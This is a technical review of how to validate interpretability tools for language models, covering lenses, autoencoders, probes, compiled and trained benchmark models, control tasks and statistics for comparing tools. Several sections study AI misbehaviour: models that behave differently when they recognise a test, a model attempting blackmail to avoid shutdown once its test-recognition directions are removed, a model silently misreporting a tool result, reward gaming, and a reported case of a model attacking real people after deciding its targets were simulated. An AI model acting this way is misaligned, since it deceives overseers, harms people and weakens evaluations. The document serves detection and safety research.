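In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions help explain ordinary behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated what a piece of code returns in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 many such transcripts, each with a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to an autoencoder, an oracle or a sparse autoencoder didn't improve its predictions for either of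 two target models.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. A description, like a lens readout, can therefore be evidence of what the model represents, but not of whether the model uses that representation.

Better training can reduce some of these failures. Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training iterations in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and accuracy improved substantially. Using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also found that scores on maths reasoning and historical period declined after the first 100 iterations while reconstruction, as measured by FVE, kept improving, so FVE is a poor guide to when to stop training.

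The heavy use of compute is harder to fix. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### InversionView

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, avoid free description altogether. They look for other inputs that give nearly the same activation, and ask what those inputs have in common. For an activation z and a function f that maps an input to its activation, the set is

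all inputs x for which distance(f(x), z) ≤ ε

If the set for "sushi" included sentences about tempura and origami but not paella, the activation would seem to encode Japan rather than the particular dish.

A small trained decoder suggests candidate inputs, and the original model then runs each one to measure how far its activation is from the one being studied. This catches any suggested input that doesn't match. The decoder can still miss a whole group of matching inputs, which would make the activation look more specific than it is. Huang and colleagues checked for this by listing inputs exhaustively in one case study and by constructing counterexamples.

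One test used a two-layer model trained to count how often a letter occurs in a string. For a string with three occurrences of "g", inputs with three and four occurrences gave similar activations before the first MLP. After it, only inputs with three fell within the threshold. One layer later, at the position that predicts the count, changing the letter had little effect on the activation, so the activation encoded the count but mostly not the letter. Patching confirmed the path the information took through the model. On the indirect object identification task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, the method's results agreed with the known roles of the attention heads.

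The user still has to choose ε, and Huang and colleagues set it so that they could read out coherent concepts. Researchers should report results at several values of ε. The decoders in these two studies also learned from the task's own inputs, which is much easier than searching all possible prompts for a large model.

### Asking a model about its own activations

It would be simpler to ask the target model directly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters could detect changes to their own activations. Each model received a normal benchmark question. In some runs, Ferrara altered the residual stream at layer 16, and the model then had to report whether its computation had changed.

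Sham runs used the same questions but altered nothing, to detect a model that always answers yes. Other runs used a random change meant to disturb the output equally, to test whether the model noticed the particular change or only general damage. A separate copy of the model was given only the visible text, to show how much could be inferred from that text alone.

No model did better than chance. The reports had an AUC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs from the two most heavily tested models.

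Two positive controls show that the change was detectable. A linear probe on the same activations detected it with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, and made no errors on held-out examples at the later layers tested. A copy of Qwen2.5 7B trained to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs right, even though the directions used in the test were not in its training data.

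The trained model learned to detect a replacement at the first three token positions, but this change may have been unusually easy to notice because those positions often act as attention sinks. The random changes were also properly matched only for Qwen, though this matters little because no model could beat the sham runs.

Qwen answered "no change" on essentially every trial, which gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever it represents internally. But it was less confident in that answer when its activations had been altered, and its confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUC of 0.647. Its confidence therefore carried some information about the change that its yes-or-no answer did not. Larger models may do better, since Ferrara cites earlier work by Lindsey in which a large model sometimes detected and named a concept that the experimenter had injected.

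Ferrara's controls would work just as well for testing a describer. If the describer misses a change that a probe finds, the describer is probably at fault. If it reports a change in a sham run, its report isn't based on the activations.

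## Testing methods where the right answer is known

Ferrara chose which runs to alter, and so could score the models' reports. Nobody has such a list of right answers for an ordinary trained model, but researchers can create cases where they know the answer. They can build a transformer that runs a known program, train a model to have a hidden behaviour, or set up a case in which there is nothing to find. They can then count how often a method is wrong. But all of these cases differ from the models people want to understand.

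### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

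One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph. Here an intermediate variable, is_x, feeds into the output.
2. List the values that each variable can take.
3. Turn each operation into a block of weights. An MLP block sets is_x to 1 for "x" and 0 for any other token, and an attention head averages is_x over the positions so far.
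4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own entries in the residual stream, which no other variable uses.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model has 14 entries in its residual stream. Twelve hold the input, one holds is_x and one holds the output. The first attention part and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because every layer needs both parts.

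This is precise enough to test several tools in this report. After the first MLP, changing is_x from 1 to 0 at the first token should change the last answer from 1/2 to 1/4. At the same place, changing the entry that marks the token as "x" should not affect the answer, because the model no longer uses that entry. A probe would find the same information in both entries. A circuit-finding method should leave out the two idle parts.

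Writing RASP programs is slow, so for *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) had GPT-4 attempt 121 of them and wrote the ones it got wrong by hand. They put each program through five checks, the last of which compares the compiled transformer with the intended function on 1,000 inputs. Most programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43. A method tested on such varied programs is less likely to score well just because it suits one of them.

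Compiled models are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own entries in the activation vector, so a method that reads single entries could work perfectly on them and fail on a real model. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend their collection for testing methods but not for developing them, and Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar.

Thurnherr and Scheurer also argue that any method that works on trained transformers should work on compiled ones. That is reasonable for circuit finding but less so for lenses. A J-lens relies on a model's tendency to put its concepts into words later in a text, and a model that outputs fractions never puts is_x into words.

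Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream into fewer entries to try to make compiled models more realistic. The "x" program still worked with 6 entries instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was also almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The compressed model seems to have encoded where each token should go differently, so the program no longer described exactly how the model worked.

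### Training a model to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, start from the other end. They take a small transformer with ordinary random weights, assign each step of a known circuit to one of its components, and train it with three goals:

- The model should give the right answer.
- If a component in the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output should change as the program's output would.
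- If a component outside the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output should stay the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third goal, which penalises any effect on the output from components outside the circuit. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the model adds the outputs of three components. A is in the circuit and outputs 3x, while B and C are outside it and output x and 2 − x. For x = 1 the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching A from a run with x = 5 gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which matches the program. But patching B from the same run gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so B affects the output when, according to the answer key, it shouldn't.

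InterpBench has 86 models. 85 follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the circuit for the sentences about John and Mary. Their weights look much more like those of naturally trained models than Tracr's do. However, the known circuits don't fully account for the models' outputs. Setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output, although replacing them with their averages did not. Training only required that changes in these components from one input to another not affect the output, so they could still make a constant contribution.

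Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. ACDC, which cuts connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent (p ≈ 0.0004). If we drew one score at random from each of these two methods, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two.

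ACDC did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that takes gradients at several points. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a test on 16 models may have been too small to find a difference.

Plain attribution patching did poorly, perhaps partly because of the benchmark itself. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on such simple models will also fail on large ones. This is doubtful for methods that use gradients, so their scores here should be compared with their scores on naturally trained models, such as most of those in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

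### Models with a planted behaviour

A compiled model can't show whether a tool detects information that a language model doesn't reveal in its output. To test that, researchers fine-tune a language model to have a secret and check whether the tool finds it. They call the fine-tuned model a model organism. The Gemma models with secret words and the Claude model that exploited reward models are both examples.

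Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints more often when a prompt looked like a test than when it looked like real use. Type hints are optional notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. They then resampled the models' written reasoning until they could detect no remark about being tested. Type-hint use still differed between the two settings, by 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for such remarks would have missed the difference.

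The second model is the better test bed. With a gap of 7%, the type hints in a single response are weak evidence about whether the model treated the prompt as a test. The experimenters know which prompts were meant to look like tests, but a detector can predict that label correctly from the prompt alone.

The main weakness of planted behaviours is that fine-tuning may make them unusually easy to find. In a review of the J-lens paper, Nanda warns that fine-tuning can disturb a model's internals, for example by making the model represent the subject of its fine-tuning data all the time. Other researchers have recovered that subject by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text. A tool that finds a planted secret might therefore miss one that a model learned during ordinary training.

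A simple check is to run the tool on text that has nothing to do with the secret. If the tool still reveals the secret, the test is too easy, and mixing more ordinary text into the fine-tuning data may make it harder. Training a second model on similar data without the secret also helps, because some tools may respond to any fine-tuning on that subject.

The labels can be less certain than they look. One popular test behaviour is silent hint-following, in which a model takes its answer from a hint in the prompt without mentioning the hint in its reasoning. Labelling this behaviour requires judging whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 reasoning traces from 12 open models, all from cases where the hint had influenced the answer. One classifier searched for fixed word patterns, another combined such a search with a language model, and the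 third was Claude Sonnet 4 acting as a judge. Young concludes that how often a model admits to using hints depends on the classifier and is not an objective property of the model. A detector trained on one classifier's labels may therefore learn some of that classifier's mistakes.

### Random weights

If a method explains what a model has learned, its results should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. It randomized the classifier's weights, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights.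 The maps had looked convincing, probably because they traced the outlines of objects in the image.

The result of such a test also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed the test on these images. So a method that fails on one dataset may still be useful on another.

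Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of those models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights.

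A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the researchers gave it to a language model along with texts in which some tokens were marked, and the model had to classify whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped on the largest model studied, but the randomised versions scored lower on the smallest.

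The scoring procedure itself worked. In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no feature could respond consistently to a word, and scores fell to near chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on which word is at each position. A feature that responds only to "sushi" is easy to describe, and the network doesn't have to learn anything to produce it. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the randomised models most features stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that a high average description score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing.

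One could apply the same control to a lens by keeping a model's word vectors and unembedding, randomising everything in between, refitting the lens and running the sushi prompt again. If "Japan" still appeared, it would have to come from a similarity between the vectors for "sushi" and "Japan", since the randomised layers would contain no facts.

### Control tasks for probes

The random-label check for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang, who introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts parts of speech, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives every word a random one, so that "walk" might be an adjective throughout the dataset. The measure is

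selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe predicted real part-of-speech labels with 94.28% accuracy and random labels with 74.48% accuracy. The difference, 19.80 percentage points, is the probe's selectivity. Because the probe also got most of the random labels right, its 94% accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on this task than small neural networks with similar accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer simple probes.

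Low selectivity can result from the control task rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* reports that another test had ranked the same probe as the most selective, and it attributes the conflict to the assumption behind control tasks that activations contain no information about random labels. They usually do contain some, because they encode which word is present and the word determines the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control task is odd because it always gives a word the same label, whereas in real text "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label.

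High selectivity can mislead too. It doesn't show that the representation encodes the property in question, although Barez and colleagues interpret it that way. Random labels have no connection with any property, so a probe can do better on the real labels than on random ones by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. If most of the examples about Japan happened to be about food, a probe that detected food would be highly selective for "Japan".

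A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Patches from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could predict well by detecting only the activation's position.

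Suppose half the activations come from an early position, where 80% of patches work, and half from a late one, where 20% do. A probe that detects only position would have an AUC of 0.80. To check for this, the researchers train a second probe on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In the example, this control would also score about 0.80, so the selectivity, which is the difference between the two scores, would be zero. In the experiment, all 50 probes for the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have detected something besides position.

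### A preregistered test of the J-lens

A commenter on Nanda's review reported a test on a model organism that had been made to follow hints silently. The commenter used Neuronpedia's ready-made J-lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect which responses did this. The test included several controls, and the commenter set the criteria for success in advance.

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| J-lens on held-out data | 0.746 |
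| Word counts on held-out data | 0.690 |
| J-lens on the same questions without hints | 0.591 (interval 0.532–0.659) |
| J-lens after removing the written reasoning | 0.620 |
| J-lens after removing random stretches of text instead | 0.59 |

The metric is unnamed in the comment but is most likely AUC. If so, a score of 0.746 would mean that the detector ranks a randomly chosen response with the hidden behaviour above a randomly chosen one without it about 75% of the time.

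The word-count baseline, TF-IDF, counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that are common across the texts, and typically passes the result to a simple classifier. It does not use the model's activations. The J-lens beat it by 0.056, less than the margin the commenter had set beforehand, so the commenter did not count this as a win and called the lens's advantage over reading the transcript unproven.

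That seems right given the likely uncertainty. If the metric is AUC, the interval in the table is about as wide as I'd expect from roughly 150 examples of each kind. With the same number of held-out examples, the lead of 0.056 would have a margin of error of about 0.06 to 0.08, depending on how often the two detectors make the same mistakes.

The third row is the negative control. Each question with a hint was paired with a version without one, and the commenter gave the version without a hint the same label as the one with it. Since a model can't follow a hint that isn't there, a sound detector should score at chance on these versions. The score was 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance, concluding that the lens did not falsely indicate hidden behaviour.

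If the metric is AUC, chance is 0.5, which lies outside the interval. The lens may have picked up something the twins share, such as the question's difficulty, if models rely on hints more when a question is hard. If the metric is accuracy, 0.59 could be chance, because always guessing the more common label would score 0.59 if 59% of the examples had it. Running the word-count baseline on the same twins would show how much of the baseline's score comes from the questions.

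Removing the written reasoning lowered the lens's score from 0.746 to 0.620, close to the 0.591 on questions with no hint. The commenter is therefore generous in also reporting that the lens's signal survived the removal, unlike that of the trained describers tested on the same model. The comparison with random removal shows only that removing the reasoning lowered the score no more than removing other text did.

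This commenter's test covers only one lens and one planted behaviour, so it can't show how well the J-lens detects hidden behaviour in general. If the lens was fitted to the original Qwen model and not to the fine-tuned one, refitting it might raise the score. Still, the commenter fixed the criteria in advance, published the materials and reported that the result fell short of the criteria, so the test deserves more weight than a few striking readouts. It is reasonable evidence that a J-lens can respond to a hidden behaviour, and a good reason to ask for a text-only baseline whenever someone proposes using the lens as a monitor.

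### Choosing the comparison before looking

A baseline should be the best simpler method that receives the same text as the tool. A language model that reads the transcript may not be the strongest choice. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, presents nine tasks about analysing written reasoning on which a GPT-5.2 monitor does poorly when the data differ from the examples it was given. On such data, probes and TF-IDF often did better than language-model monitors. It therefore makes sense to run both a language model and a word-counting method such as TF-IDF, and to include test data from a different source than the training data.

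The sample size needed depends on how big a lead in AUC would make the tool worth using. For an AUC of around 0.7 with n examples of each kind, the standard error is about 0.36 ÷ √n, or 0.03 for n = 150. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 0.05, a test needs about 800 examples of each kind if the two detectors' errors are unrelated, and about 400 if their correlation is 0.5. Each example has to come from a different question, because fifty tokens from one response, or ten responses to one question, are much less informative than the same number of independent examples.

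The layer, token position and word list also need to be chosen on separate data. With 150 examples of each kind, a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5, give or take 0.03. Trying 20 unrelated useless detectors and reporting the best gives an AUC of about 0.56 on average.

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks responses, but a monitor needs a cut-off score for flagging them. Researchers should also choose this cut-off on separate data, based on how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses contain the hidden behaviour, and the cut-off catches 40% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The monitor flags 40 real cases and 495 false ones, so about one flag in 13 is correct. Whether that is good enough depends on how much work it takes to check a flag, which the researcher can determine before running the detector.

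## Comparing the findings of different tools

The last step in a check is often to see whether a second tool gives the same result. If it does, how much weight the agreement deserves depends on how plausible the result was beforehand, how often each tool is wrong, and whether the tools tend to be wrong about the same things.

Suppose researchers use two tools to test 1,000 claims like "this activation represents Japan", and 100 of the claims are true. Each tool flags 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones as true. The first tool therefore flags 80 true claims and 180 false ones, so a claim it flags has a 31% chance of being true. If the second tool's errors are independent of the first's, it also flags 64 of the 80 true claims and 36 of the 180 false ones, so a claim flagged by both has a 64% chance of being true. If the second tool makes exactly the same errors as the first, it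 flags the same 260 claims, and the chance stays at 31%.

Most pairs of tools fall in between. If the second tool repeats the first tool's result half the time and gives an independent result the other half, both tools flag 72 true claims and 108 false ones. A claim flagged by both then has a 40% probability of being true, so even partial overlap removes most of the benefit.

Researchers can use negative controls to estimate how much two tools' errors overlap. If each tool wrongly flags 40 of 200 controls and their errors are independent, about 8 controls should be flagged by both. If 30 are flagged by both, the tools share three quarters of their mistakes.

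### Where shared errors come from

Two tools can make the same error because both are run on the same prompt. On the sushi prompt, a lens and a describer may both return "Japan" only because the prompt contains the word "sushi". A third tool may well do the same, so it is often more useful to try a second prompt than to add another tool.

Tools can also share vocabulary directions. The J-lens, the R-lens and neuron labels derived from a J-lens all depend on the model's unembedding, so a token that the unembedding is biased towards could appear in all three.

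*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* builds an attribution graph for the prompt (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with J-lens vectors as the nodes. The values 21, 42 and 49 appear in the order the calculation requires, as they do in the lens readouts from Claude Opus 4.5. But the graph can only show concepts that have a J-lens vector, and most of the influence on the answer passes through remainder nodes, which hold everything else. The match between the graph and the readouts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

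Interventions on this graph are more informative. The graph shows a "doubled" node feeding into 42, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 also made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). If the swaps had only pushed the model towards numbers associated with 63, both replacements with 63 would have given the same answer.

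Using the same judge for two tools can make them seem to agree when they don't, and this is easy to overlook. Researchers often ask a language model whether token lists and written descriptions mention a concept. If that model can see the sushi prompt, it may accept "Asian" or "island" as a mention of Japan in both tools' outputs. Hiding the prompt from the judge helps, as does scoring one of the tools with a fixed word list.

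### Repeating a result without the lens

Researchers can avoid shared vocabulary by building directions from activations alone. The J-lens paper did this for the same arithmetic prompt on Opus 4.5. To change 21 to another value, the experimenters averaged the activations over many prompts in which the first step gave the new value, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it gave 21. They added the difference to the residual stream at one layer, then repeated the experiment at other layers.

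Changing each value flipped the model's answer at about the depth where the J-lens first showed that value. This agreement is much better evidence than the match with the graph, because the average differences don't use the unembedding and no judge had to interpret them. But it covers only three numbers in one kind of sum, and doesn't show that the lens is equally reliable for a concept like "fictional".

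### Three tools given to the same auditing agent

The J-lens paper also compares the J-lens with sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders on messier questions. An AI agent received a transcript from Claude Opus 4.6 and had to judge claims about what the model had represented while producing it. The agent could choose any token and get a readout from one tool. The J-lens readout was the top 25 tokens at layer 71.

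The agent made ten attempts at each of 18 claims about six transcripts. A language model scored each answer out of 10, giving up to five points for correctness and up to five for the evidence.

| What happened in the transcript | Claims | J-lens score compared with written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to commit blackmail, without mentioning a test | 1 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Ended a couplet with "rabbit" | 4 | Similar or slightly higher |
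| Reported 491 when a tool had returned 492 | 4 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Worked out 24 repeatedly but kept writing 48 | 3 | Similar or slightly higher |
| Answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because even numbers earned a reward | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

With the J-lens, the agent did modestly better than with a sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one.

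The correct answers came from the natural language autoencoder study, which gives that tool an advantage. Its score of 10.0 partly shows that an agent can rediscover what the tool had already found. If the describer had invented something that the researchers accepted, the J-lens would lose points for not showing it. The J-lens's good scores on four transcripts are therefore more informative than its poor scores on the other two.

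All three agents were themselves Opus 4.6 and could also read the transcript. Running a fourth agent with the transcript but no tool would show how many of the claims a careful reader could guess.

One claim about the reward transcript was that the model registered having achieved a hidden goal and suspected a test. The lens showed "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent called weak and ambiguous evidence. The agent lost points for this answer, but it seems reasonable, since the prompt itself contained a reward function.

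### Case studies checked by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several findings from their natural language autoencoders with other methods. In the tool-call case, the model had to use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's.

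An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, and they influenced the final answer more than an "ends in 92" feature that was active on the tool's output. The graph used sparse-autoencoder features, so it didn't depend on the describer. It also showed the relative influence of the two numbers, which a description can't do.

For the replies in Russian, the training data provided a check from outside the model. Across five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions kept mentioning the coming language well before the model used it. They hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so a general tendency to mention languages can't explain the pattern. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language.

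This strongly supports the suspicion about the data, but it supports less strongly the claim that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The same data could have taught a model to answer a certain style of English in Russian without representing anything about the user.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that sparse-autoencoder features generally support the descriptions, even though many of their specific claims are false. This can happen because the features tend to be broader than those claims. For example, a feature for historical records would support a description that names the wrong chronicle. Agreement between these two tools is therefore better evidence for a description's theme than for its details.

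### An earlier comparison by steering

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders and probes by how well each could steer a model. They reasoned that if a tool has correctly identified the feature for coffee, strengthening that feature should make the model write about coffee.

Bhalla and colleagues used ten topics, such as chess, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3 8B. For the lenses and autoencoders, they turned an activation into feature scores, raised the chosen score above all the others, and converted the scores back into an activation. The lenses had no built-in way to convert the scores back, so the researchers used an approximate inverse of the matrix that produces them.

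The logit lens generally did best, probably because automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features are often wrong and probes learn spurious correlations. But the steered text often became less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of the methods.

The test suits lenses because each of their features is a token, and a method succeeded if the topic appeared in the output. The logit lens's direction for "coffee" comes from the weights that make the model output "coffee", so passing the test doesn't show that an earlier layer represents coffee. The ranking is therefore much more useful for choosing a way to push a model towards a word than for choosing a way to find intermediate concepts. The ranking also predates the J-lens and natural language autoencoders.

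### Did the model silently recognise a test?

Researchers have used several tools to examine whether models recognise tests without saying so. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is.

In the blackmail scenario, an AI assistant that can read a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The claim to check is that the model represents this situation as a test and that this representation affects what it does.

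The J-lens surfaced "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the prompt. On the emails about the affair, it surfaced "leverage" and "scandal". These results support a claim about what can be decoded from the model, but "fake" could mean either that the whole scenario is artificial or that an email within the story looks forged.

A sparse-autoencoder feature gives some support to the first meaning. The feature is active on hoax and April Fools' science papers, and on the blackmail prompt it is most active on the stock phrases in the emails. When the researchers suppressed it, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. They got the feature's label from the J-lens, so the label isn't independent evidence, but the suppression result doesn't depend on it.

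**Agreement with written descriptions.** The developers then compared the J-lens with a natural language autoencoder on Claude Opus 4.6. They reduced each readout to one number:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

The J-lens score is an average over the middle layers, where J-lens readouts tend to be most meaningful. In a set of automated audits, a grader that read the written descriptions flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken test awareness. The J-lens score separated these from a sample of 594 other positions with an AUC of 0.853.

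That is good agreement about ranking, but the two tools would still share few flags. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged 5% of the other positions would catch about 44% of the 198 that the grader flagged. Over all 94,000 positions, the lens would flag about 87 of the grader's 198 and about 4,700 others.

Both tools' results also changed as expected when researchers made the situation more or less test-like. Steering the model towards "test" raised the J-lens score on all six evaluations tried, and steering it away lowered the score. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the average score on all eleven evaluations, and the drop was clear on eight.

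However, both tools were tested with the same transcripts, rewritten prompts and steering direction, so a flaw in any of these would affect both. The subject of a text can also cause errors in both tools. The written descriptions flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A lens score based on the word "simulation" could easily produce the same error. On the J-lens measure, four of the 16 evaluations didn't score above ordinary coding sessions, and six didn't score above ordinary chats.

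Nanda adds that both methods probably depend on the structure of the model's embedding space, so some correlation is expected. In the review of the J-lens paper, Nanda still takes the agreement as some support for each method. If the J-lens detected silent test awareness, Nanda would consider it moderately more likely that the model had it.

To test whether the model used these directions, the experimenters listed 28 tokens that clearly referred to artificiality, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "mock". They removed the J-lens directions for these tokens from Sonnet 4.5 at every position in the middle layers, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

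| | Directions intact | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

The 13 cases are unlikely to be due to chance. But the model still refused in most runs without the directions, often because it reasoned that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. Recognising the test was therefore at most part of the reason for its good behaviour.

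But the model usually wrote its recognition down in this experiment, so the recognition wasn't silent. The evidence for silent recognition comes mainly from Opus 4.6, and the evidence that recognition affects blackmail comes from Sonnet 4.5. To combine the two into one claim, we have to assume that the models are alike in this respect.

Nanda objects that removing the direction for "test" may just make the model less likely to write the word. A model that has written "this is clearly a test of my ethics" will probably go on to refuse, because the text it has written becomes part of its input. The ablation could therefore have changed the behaviour by changing the sampled text, whether or not the model's earlier recognition of the test mattered by itself.

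Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because the intact model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. There were about 52 such runs, based on the reported rates. If leaving out the remark were enough to produce the 7% blackmail rate, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This is evidence against the objection, but it isn't decisive, because the 52 runs may have come mostly from versions of the scenario that rarely lead to blackmail.

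An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would leave the directions intact and resample the model's reasoning until it contained no remark about a test, as Montoya and colleagues did with their coding models. If about 7% of runs then ended in blackmail, the missing remarks would explain the result. If the rate stayed near zero, removing the directions must have done more than suppress the remarks. Blocking individual words wouldn't be enough, because the model could still write "none of this seems real".

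The reverse experiment would give the intact and altered models identical written reasoning, again with no remark about a test, and compare how likely each is to attempt blackmail next. Any difference would have to come from their activations. A third condition should remove 28 unrelated J-lens directions that are equally active, to check whether general disruption also leads to blackmail.

Even a model's written statement that a situation isn't real can be a poor guide to what drives its behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its evaluation. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly,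 it said an attack would harm real people.

A lens that outputs "simulation" might be detecting an excuse the model is about to give rather than a belief that determines what it does. An intervention that changes how strongly the model represents the targets as real, without changing the text, would help distinguish the two possibilities.

### Reading a disagreement

In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose one tool flags a claim and an equally good, independent tool doesn't. This happens for 16 true claims and 144 false ones, so the two results cancel out and the probability that the claim is true returns to 10%.

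A positive finding from one tool and a negative finding from another don't cancel out if the second tool often misses things. Suppose the second tool detects only 40% of true claims but wrongly flags only 5% of false ones. If it finds nothing after the first tool has flagged a claim, the claim still has a 22% probability of being true, about twice the probability before either tool was used. Roughly the same applies when a J-lens fails to show a concept that has no single-token name.

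Some disagreements disappear once the claims are written out in full. In the arithmetic prompt on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the J-lens directions for 17 and 4 had essentially no effect on the model's answer, although changing the 17 in the prompt to 18 would change the correct answer. The model must use the number, but apparently not through the direction that the lens reads.

The tool-call case has a similar explanation. The J-lens showed "secret" right after the tool returned its wrong result, while the written descriptions referred to deception only when the model reported its own number. The system prompt had said that users couldn't see tool outputs, so "secret" may refer to that rather than to a plan to deceive.

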